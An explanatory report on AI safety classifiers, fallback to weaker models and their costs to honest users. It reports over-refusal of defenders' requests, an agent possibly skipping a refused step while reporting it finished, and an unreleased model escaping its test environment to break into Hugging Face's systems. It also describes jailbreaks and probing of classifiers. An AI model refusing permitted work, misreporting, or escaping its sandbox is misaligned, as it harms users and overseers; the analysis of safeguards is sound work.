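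A narrower check would spare these users, but reconstruction attacks hide requests in this kind of surrounding material. A narrow check is even less effective with agents. A user may type one sentence and leave the agent to read source code, run programs and examine the results for hours, so most of the evidence of what is happening comes from text the user didn't type.

That evidence can take time to build up. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In ordinary use, the user would already have received the model's output from those turns. Early turns may contain little more than reading and setup, and in separate tests Anthropic found that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making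 any progress on offensive tasks. Still, a developer judging such a safeguard should check how far each task had got when it was flagged, as well as how many tasks the safeguard flagged.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

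| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1%. In general, if harmful requests make up a share b of the traffic (the base rate), and the classifier catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flags that are correct is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, f affects this share far more than r does. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change it. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.05% would leave about 500 wrong flags, and roughly one flag in six would be correct.

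In this example, refusing every flagged request would turn away about a hundred honest people for each wrongdoer stopped. Sending those requests to a fallback model also denies the wrongdoer the strong model's help, but the honest people still get an answer, which for many of them will be nearly as good.

A developer can also reasonably set a lower threshold for diverting requests than for refusing them, because honest users lose less when they are diverted by mistake than when they are refused. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that diverting it would prevent, and C the loss to an honest user who is diverted. Diverting is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H), so a smaller C lowers the threshold.

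This reasoning can be abused, because a developer who regards fallbacks as nearly harmless has little incentive to reduce wrong flags. C is also not small for a virologist who needs the strong model's full ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that the safeguards flag too many requests but argues that critics compare them with the wrong alternative. He says that without them Anthropic would not have released the strong model to everyone, so users would have had Opus all the time instead of about 5% of the time. That is a good defence of launching with crude classifiers, but it weakens as better ones become possible.

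False positives are more common in some fields than in others. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, so it charges for Fable requests that those classifiers block before the model answers. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point.

### The safety margin

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. In the example above, suppose a lower threshold caught all 100 harmful requests but wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. The service would catch one more harmful request and divert 19,998 more harmless ones. That would be unreasonable for most kinds of harm, but it might be justified if the one request came from somebody building a biological weapon.

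Setting the threshold low on purpose creates a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a range of requests from clearly benign, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. Anthropic wants to block the ambiguous and harmful ones, but it sets the boundary among requests that are probably benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology made each miss more dangerous, and the company wanted to release the model's other abilities widely and soon. The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Margins for later models also vary with ability. Fable 5.1 has a wider cyber margin than Opus 5 because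 it is better at cyber tasks, and Anthropic expects most requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to trigger no fallback.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. In a simplified picture, a jailbreak lowers a request's score. Suppose it lowers the score of a request for a working exploit from 0.9 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would miss the request, but a threshold of 0.5 would still catch it. With the lower threshold, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would otherwise have scored between 0.5 and 0.8, which are less dangerous on average. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests, but not the core harmful behaviour.

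Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor class. The best-known came from Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later trained a classifier against the technique. Its tests supported the classification because they showed that the jailbreak gave little uplift. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic's own rules treat exploit development as high-risk whatever other models can do, so the jailbreak was less clearly minor in the type of activity it unlocked.

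The margin gives little protection against a jailbreak that makes a plainly harmful request look innocent. In the simplified picture, such an attack lowers the request's score from 0.9 to almost zero, and any threshold low enough to catch it would block nearly everyone. A universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of requests, so developers need other defences against it.

A better classifier, unlike a lower threshold, can reduce wrong flags without missing more harmful requests. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly, so the developer can narrow the margin at the same level of safety. Anthropic attributes its biology update to a classifier that had become better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. More recently, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked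 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong.

### What the text leaves out

Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would still make some errors, because it can't verify from the text who is asking or whether they have permission. A security tester with a signed contract and a criminal can send the same request about the same hospital network, and both can claim to be authorized.

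The main model is also an unreliable judge of claims of authorisation. Anthropic's behavioural audit found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of this kind somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This is a reason to use a separate classifier and train it to give such claims little weight. But a classifier that ignores them treats an honest tester and a criminal alike, so it either reroutes the tester's legitimate request or lets the criminal's request reach the main model.

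In biology, legitimate work can require dangerous steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated wrongdoers know how to use this ambiguity to disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research.

Classifiers can use indirect evidence instead. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which most users receive it. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the binary, so the type of file is a clue to who is asking. The rule is sensible but imperfect, since anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, and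 Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

A check of a single request also misses what the same person asked earlier or from another account, and what happens to the answer afterwards. A harmless-looking script may complete an attack whose other parts came from elsewhere.

Tests of the classifiers can miss these gaps. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive work, Anthropic took cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model identify the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. But the grader could not independently verify who the users were. If an attacker's session looked defensive, the test would count it as defensive and credit a classifier for letting it through.

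## Choosing the model that answers and telling the user

Once a classifier flags a request, the developer has to decide what the sender gets back. Many of those senders will be honest, so the response has to be tolerable to them as well as unhelpful to an attacker.

### Block, pause, check again or hand over

Blocking a request means that no model answers it, so a wrongdoer gets nothing, but neither does an honest user whom the classifier misjudged. Blocking makes most sense when a weaker model's answer would be useless or no safer. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning. Falling back to Opus would be pointless because Opus has no access to that reasoning. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, recommends no second model for these requests and advises changing the prompt. Honest developers also trigger this block, for instance by asking the model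 to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer.

If a user turns off automatic switching in Claude, a flagged message pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a weaker model. This suits people who would rather rephrase a question than accept a worse answer. It is much less convenient for someone running an agent overnight, because the agent would stop at the first flag until they came back.

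The developer can also hold the answer while a slower, more careful check runs. If the answer passes, the user gets the strong model's full work and loses only time. The developer pays for the extra computing and still has to decide what to do when an answer fails.

Sending the request to a weaker model gives most users a quick reply, but attackers get one too, so the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic chose its next most capable model, Opus 4.8, to keep the loss to honest users as small as possible without using Fable itself.

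### Which model takes over

Anthropic now chooses the response by category as well as by model. The table shows its rules for Fable 5.2 in early December 2026 and for the two Opus models in November 2026.

| Flagged request | Asked of Fable 5.2 | Asked of Opus 5.5 | Asked of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 |
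| Development of the most advanced language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; the special classifiers do not apply |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 follow the same rules as Fable 5.2. The table predates the December 8 cryptography safeguards, for which Anthropic names no fallback.

The fallback models differ because Opus 5 did not improve equally in every field. Anthropic says Opus 5 is better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, and that it trails Mythos 5 by much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which would often flag Fable's flagged cyber requests again, so those requests go straight to Opus 4.8.

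Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so Opus 5 can answer dual-use biology questions rerouted from Fable and Opus 5.5. But Anthropic also runs a narrower set of classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models, and these still apply after a fallback. A question about how a virus binds to a cell might be rerouted from Fable to Opus 5 and answered, while the classifiers should block a request for help with a weapon on both models.

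In June 2026, flagged requests in every category with a fallback went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since upgraded the fallback to Opus 5 for biology and AI development but kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, even though Fable has improved twice. A security engineer whose request is wrongly flagged now loses more than in June, because the gap between Fable and Opus 4.8 has grown.

### How much weaker the fallback model must be

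The gap between the two models also makes fallback safe. Suppose that answering a harmful request gives an attacker 100 units of uplift if the strong model answers and 30 if the fallback model does, and that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests.

If the developer blocks every flagged request, only the missed 5% get help, and the average uplift per harmful request is 0.05 × 100 = 5. With fallback, the missed requests still contribute 5, but the other 95% get the weaker model's help, so the average rises to 5 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5, nearly seven times as much. If the fallback model's own safeguards stop 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, the average drops to 5 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 30, or about 7.9.

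The average uplift that remains is (1 − r)S + r(1 − q)W, where S is the strong model's uplift, W is the fallback model's uplift, r is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and q is the share of those caught requests that the fallback model's safeguards then stop. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumptions | Block | Fallback without its own safeguards | Fallback that stops 90% |
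|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches 95%; fallback uplift is 30 | 5 | 33.5 | 7.9 |
| Classifier catches 99%; fallback uplift is 30 | 1 | 30.7 | 4.0 |
| Classifier catches 95%; fallback uplift is 10 | 5 | 14.5 | 6.0 |

A better classifier helps little if the fallback model has no safeguards, because each newly caught request still gets an answer worth 30. Choosing a weaker fallback model helps much more, but it gives honest users worse answers. Good safeguards on the fallback model avoid most of this trade-off, provided they stop the worst requests and let ordinary dual-use ones through, since refusing everything would be the same as blocking.

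These figures often overstate how much worse fallback is than blocking, because they assume that a blocked attacker does not then ask the weaker model directly. Where the public can use that model, blocking leaves the same 33.5 or 7.9 as fallback does, and the additional uplift comes from the decision to offer the weaker model at all. This argument does not apply when a developer sends flagged requests to a model it does not otherwise sell.

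Nobody has published a figure for Opus 4.8 that corresponds to the 30 in this example. Axios probably overstated the model's limits when it reported at Fable 5's launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests routed to it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, and that Fable 5 with its safeguards performed about as well as Opus 4.8. These results are good evidence of a large gap, but a model with a lower score can still complete part of a high-risk task, as weaker models did when Anthropic tested the Amazon researchers' jailbreak.

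The gap also changes with each release. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its September 2026 assessment. A developer that replaces the fallback model with a newer one, perhaps only to retire an old system, can narrow the gap without changing the classifier, so it should repeat the capability tests whenever it changes either model.

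### OpenAI's move from rerouting to a second check

OpenAI began with automatic fallback and later relied more on delay. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. That rating required extra safeguards, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

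OpenAI described this as a precaution, because its models had improved considerably at tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. It wanted to slow misuse while letting legitimate security research continue, and expected to divert only a very small portion of traffic. It also acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

At first, only a test version of OpenAI's Codex command-line program displayed a notice when a request was diverted to another model. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other Codex programs within days. API logs showed which model had responded. OpenAI also diverted some whole accounts, whose owners could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. It accepted that verification would not suit everyone and planned to judge individual requests in most cases instead.

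OpenAI introduced a different response with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, for the stronger versions, Sol and Terra. When OpenAI's systems flag a request or answer as potentially risky, Codex tells the user that additional safety checks are running and may take time. If the answer fails these checks, OpenAI replaces it with the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI can also apply the checks to everything an account sends after a run of risky requests.

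While the check runs, Codex may offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use this extra check. The switch is optional, and OpenAI promises that the control will not change models without telling the user. OpenAI's usage policies and other safeguards still apply to Luna.

OpenAI explains how the new system works more than why it replaced the old one. Under the old system, a programmer whom the classifier wrongly flagged got GPT-5.2's answer. Now the same programmer can wait and get Sol's answer, unless the second check makes the same mistake. This is an improvement for people with difficult problems, who need the stronger model most.

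It is less clearly an improvement for people in a hurry, who can choose Luna before they know whether Sol's answer would have passed, and so accept a weaker answer unnecessarily. If the request was harmful, safety then depends on how much less Luna can do and on its remaining safeguards, as in the calculation above. OpenAI still uses automatic fallback, as its later guidance for Daybreak users shows.

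### Handing over a conversation

The Claude apps rerun a flagged request in the same conversation, so the user doesn't have to explain everything again. According to Anthropic, the conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. One wrong flag can therefore affect many later messages, including ones that Fable would have answered without difficulty. Counting only flagged requests would understate how many messages the weaker model answers.

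Developers who build their own products on Claude must set up the handover to another model themselves. Until they do, the API returns a refusal as a normal, successful response. A company that monitors only for errors will not notice these refusals, even if customers receive empty answers.

A developer can have Anthropic's servers retry each refused request on the model Anthropic recommends for its category, or can name up to three fallback models from a permitted list for the server to try in order. The first option automatically follows changes in Anthropic's recommendations. A fixed list suits a company, such as a bank, that has tested one model and doesn't want another to answer its customers. Both methods respond only to a classifier's refusal, so if Fable is overloaded, the developer gets the ordinary error.

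The fallback model can also be overloaded, in which case the server skips the retry and returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. Otherwise, a sudden wave of flagged requests could leave users with refusals instead of weaker answers.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's servers keep a record of which model took over and usually send later requests in that conversation straight to it. This avoids running Fable on a conversation that its classifiers would probably flag again. For this purpose, the servers store a hash of the conversation, a kind of digital fingerprint, rather than its text.

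The handover is harder when a classifier interrupts an answer the user is already reading. If the developer streams the answer, so the text appears as the model writes it, the fallback model receives the unfinished text and continues from there. If the developer instead waits for complete answers, the server discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. Most fallback models can't read Fable's private reasoning, so the server removes it.

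A fallback model that takes over a long conversation can build on plans and code that the stronger model has already written. Testing the fallback model only with fresh requests may therefore underestimate W, the uplift it gives after a real handover. Developers should also test it on conversations that the stronger model began.

A main agent may assign parts of a job to several subagents, each making its own requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a refusal moves only the affected agent to the fallback model, while the others stay on Fable. It also warns that functions such as "retry" buttons often build their own requests and can omit the fallback setting. A finished report may therefore contain work by two models, with a gap where a refused request had no fallback.

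### Recording which model answered

Anyone measuring these systems needs to know which model produced each result. Bricken and colleagues point out that statistics recorded under the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. A company might conclude that Fable had become worse at chemistry when Opus had written the answers.

The problem is more serious in a benchmark. Suppose the strong model would solve 80% of the tasks and the fallback model 40%. Suppose also that the classifier flags a quarter of the tasks, and that these are as hard as the rest on average. With fallback, the measured score is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. Without fallback, each refusal counts as a failure and the score is 60%. The strong model's own score is still 80%. All three numbers are useful but measure different things, and a reader who sees only "Fable, 60%" can't tell whether the model is weak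 or the classifier is cautious.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the institute's testing software, records the model that was asked and the model that answered, and counts the fallbacks in each test item. Inspect can also raise an error when a classifier refuses. By default, a refusal normally scores zero, which the institute notes is indistinguishable from a real failure at the task.

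Published results can name the fallback model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company Artificial Analysis listed its entry as Claude Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" and ranked it four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index. This combined score is the right measure for a customer choosing a product. Someone assessing how dangerous the underlying model is would need to test Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards, because Fable's score on a cybersecurity test would mostly reflect what Opus 4.8 can do.

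### The dispute over hidden limits

All of this depends on the developer telling users that it has changed the answer. Anthropic initially chose not to do this for requests related to developing competing frontier language models. Fable 5's system card, the safety document published with the model on June 9, 2026, described safeguards against using the model for such work, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised AI chips.

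Flagged requests in this category stayed on Fable, but Anthropic weakened the answers without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, using a steering vector (a pattern added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or using a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

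Anthropic's reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but such a rule mainly restrains people who intend to follow it. Anthropic later added a national security argument. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards protect an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

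The secrecy angered researchers within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies.

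Others objected to the restriction itself, visible or not. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, argued that to slow AI development, the company with the best model should do the opposite: stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because the frontier would then stop advancing. His proposal addresses the overall pace of development, but not Anthropic's other worry that more developers will reach the frontier without adequate safeguards. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hamper the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

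If the 0.03% estimate is right, few medical researchers would have noticed any difference, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it. This is the strongest reason to reject hidden limits. A user who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the company weakened it, so even users the limits never affect have reason to doubt the answers they get. Users also can't report being wrongly flagged if they don't know it happened. A competing laboratory that measures its own training runs might eventually detect bad advice, but a student probably would not, so the harm may fall more heavily on people who were never the target.

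Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

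In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard because the notices show them which requests were caught, so it must be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

The argument is correct about probing. Every visible fallback gives an attacker some information about where the boundary lies, and widening the boundary to compensate catches more honest users. Anthropic warned at the time of the reversal that false positives might rise, but the problem seems to have been temporary. By September 2026, with the notices in place, the company counted AI development among the categories in which its classifiers produced the fewest false positives.

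A developer can also limit how much each notice reveals. Anthropic's API, for example, gives the broad category and a general explanation. An honest user needs to know that a different model answered and roughly why, but doesn't need the classifier's score or the exact words that triggered it. Those details would be far more useful to someone trying to avoid the next flag.

### Why some blocked requests cost money

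Charging for blocked requests is another way to discourage probing. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for a request that its classifiers stopped before the model produced any output. This was fair to honest users, but it also let an attacker test the classifiers on thousands of requests and pay only for those that got through.

Anthropic now charges for such blocks in the three categories with the fewest false positives: biology, AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Blocks for cybersecurity, and for other harms outside the named categories, remain free.

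Charging for blocked biology queries would have been hard to justify in June, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all of them and honest users would have paid most of the charges. The more precise classifier introduced in August made charging more reasonable. A similar charge for cybersecurity queries would fall on many of the defenders whose requests the safety margin still catches.

Charging for blocked requests is a weak deterrent by itself. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so 100,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800. That might discourage a hobbyist, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Blocked requests also count against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much it can send in a given period, which slows large-scale probing even for attackers who don't mind the cost.

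An honest user pays less than a cent for one short question. The charge grows with the conversation, because the model's input includes everything that came before. A wrong flag at the end of a 200,000-token research session could cost $1.60 at the full input price, and the user would also pay for the fallback model's answer.

Anthropic offsets part of the cost of switching models. A model normally keeps a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at each turn. The fallback model has no such copy, and creating one cost 12.5 to 20 times as much as reading an existing one under the prices that Bricken and colleagues gave in June. Anthropic credits the difference. Its servers apply the credit automatically when they handle the fallback, but developers who write their own retry must claim it themselves.

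If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the category. If the model refuses before producing any output and a fallback model then answers, Inspect's cost estimate leaves out the refusal even if it was billed. A laboratory that tests Fable on biology may therefore receive a larger bill than Inspect estimated.

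## Finding and reducing wrong diversions

Every classifier diverts some harmless requests. To reduce these mistakes, a developer first has to measure them, and the measured rate depends heavily on what the developer counts. Anthropic's best-known figure is a share of sessions. In its early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

### What to count

If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 400 (0.25%), and every request runs the same risk, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n requests is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ. That is about 5% for a session of 20 requests, and about 63% for a user who has 20 such sessions in a month. The developer could truthfully report that the classifier wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless requests, that it affects about 5% of these sessions, or that it affects most of these users each month.

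In practice, flags are concentrated among the minority of people who ask about restricted subjects all day. The table divides 10,000 hypothetical sessions between security analysts and everyone else.

| Group | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| All users | 10,000 | 278 | 2.8% |

This service could announce that more than 97% of its sessions involved no fallback, although nine in ten of its analysts' sessions had one. Anthropic's 95% figure is consistent with that, and also with analysts rarely being interrupted. A security team choosing a model needs the fallback rate among people who do its kind of work. The share of users affected is also useful, because if many sessions involve a fallback but few users experience one, the classifier keeps diverting the same people.

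A fallback rate also counts both mistaken and correct diversions. To separate them, someone has to judge which flagged requests were harmless, and needs a standard for doing so. One possible standard is Anthropic's published categories. Blocking a request that the company classes as benign, such as one about incident response, is probably a false positive.

Anthropic's classifier is working as designed when it diverts a penetration tester who asks for an exploit under a signed contract, but the tester still loses the strong model's help. A developer that measures errors only against its own rules will miss much of the harm to professionals, so it should also estimate how often those rules divert honest users.

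### The complaints of June 2026

Security researchers objected to Fable 5's limits within days of its release. One of the clearest examples comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who read the White House's report on the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic had sent her the report to appraise and was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). By her account, the researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, then asked it to review the code for security issues, and it refused (quoted in Willison, 2026).

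Moussouris's criticism was aimed at the government's export controls on Fable, not at Anthropic. The refusal is still a good example of how the safety margin affects routine work, because a defender who asks for a code review wants to repair the code.

OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a post in which an anonymous Reddit user who did software security research complained that every question went to Opus 4.8. The complaint is consistent with Anthropic's warning that people in security should expect many fallbacks, though an anonymous post can't establish how often they happen.

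The biology limits affected people with no professional interest in biology. In *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, the software engineer Addy Osmani lists requests that went to Opus during his first few weeks with the model. They include "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, a calculator for clinical trial statistics, and a question about Fable's favourite lobe-finned fish. He still thought Fable was the best model he had used for hard problems, and he expected the filter to improve.

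In a June statement about access to its models, Anthropic cited the many complaints of overly broad safeguards as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to *Confluence for 6.14.26* (2026). The company defended the wide safety margin by saying that it let them offer the model's other abilities to everyone sooner. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company had told the outlet it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

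When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after the export controls, Anthropic added a new classifier aimed at the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic judged that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Fable, so programmers got more wrong flags for very little extra safety. The government was probably a bigger reason for the change. It had imposed the controls after learning of the technique, and it worked with Anthropic on the response.

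### Keywords or meaning?

Many users concluded that the classifiers just look for forbidden words. Osmani suspected that any text containing the letters "bio" would trigger a fallback. His example, "dependency", doesn't contain those letters, though he may have meant a software dependency with "bio" in its name. He also reported a flag on a program with a variable named "DNA".

Osmani inferred this from outside the company. Anthropic describes its classifiers as trained AI systems, and most of the examples on his list can be explained without a keyword rule. At launch the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, and a question about cells is a biology query. The variable name is better evidence for his theory, but a language model can also give too much weight to a single word.

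Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, had a similar experience with the cyber safeguards on another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5. He had built a small tool that read about a dozen technology news sites each day and listed the most important articles. After a couple of months of use, it stopped with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message.

Loukides asked Claude for the cause, and it cited its own description of one of the sites, which mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. After he edited the description, the tool ran again in a new session. This suggests that the wording mattered, but not that the classifier matches individual words. Claude's explanation was also a guess, since the classifier is a separate system.

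The original session returned the same error whatever Loukides typed, so he could not even use it to save his corrected file. He accepts that a safeguard should consider the whole conversation, because harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. But he objects to losing all the context of an innocent project. A developer could let users return to a point before the flagged text, but attackers would use the same function to keep trying, so it would need a limit.

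### Scale's study of refused defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale (2026) measured how often AI models refuse defenders' requests, which individual complaints can't show. They analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in an authorised contest, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

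The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. None of the tests involved Fable or its router. A program searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as statements that the model could not help. The study therefore measured how often the models themselves declined, not how often a separate classifier flagged a request.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The kind of task made a larger difference:

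| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These rates are probably too high. When three of the researchers read 200 replies, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program counted 50%. The ranking of tasks is more reliable than the exact rates if the program overcounted about equally for each task.

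Surprisingly, the models were more likely to refuse requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues had the requests rewritten without those statements, keeping the technical task the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a statement of permission may signal that the task is sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often falsely claim permission.

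The effect is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a sample of 2,390 conversations would suggest. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests mentioned authorisation, so the drop amounts to roughly ten fewer refusals. Models also give varying answers to the same request, so some of those ten requests might have received an answer on a second attempt anyway. Campbell and colleagues do not report testing this by resending the refused requests unchanged.

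The study also suggests that refusals depend more on the meaning of the whole request than on keywords. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest, and *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that they rely heavily on surface vocabulary. But the researchers also trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A program given only whether the request contained attack terms or claims of permission scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

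For these three models, a list of forbidden words explains few of the refusals. The models seem to have learned to refuse a broad range of requests that are close in meaning to attacks, including much defensive work. Deleting words from a list would not fix that, so the developer needs training examples of defensive requests that resemble attacks, labelled as harmless.

Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may skip the refused step and report that it has finished. Developers also tend to tell a security agent that it is authorised to analyse threats, which may make refusals more likely. Campbell and colleagues propose using a signal from the system to show authorisation, instead of a sentence in the prompt. Verified access does this by attaching permission to an account that somebody has checked.

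### The cost to defenders

Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden such refusals place on defenders. An analyst whose model refuses to take apart a piece of malware has to do it by hand, perhaps while the attack is still under way. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. Talos argues that accepting this penalty used to be worthwhile for defenders because closed models were so much better, but that open-weight models have since mostly caught up.

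Talos's main example is from July 2026. During a test with its guardrails deliberately removed, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused the forensic work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished the analysis, but later than it otherwise would have. Talos doubts that most organisations could have switched so quickly.

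The incident shows that a refusal can do harm when help is urgently needed. It is weaker evidence against fallback, because Hugging Face got a refusal rather than an answer from a less capable model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, so a fallback model of similar ability might have been too, if its safeguards had allowed the request. Talos doesn't say how long the delay lasted.

The claim that diversion hurts only defenders is also too strong, because attackers who give up on closed models lose whatever those models still do better. If open models are nearly as good, defenders can use them too, and need only the time and money to have one ready. That is still a considerable burden for a small company with no machine to run the model on and nobody who knows how.

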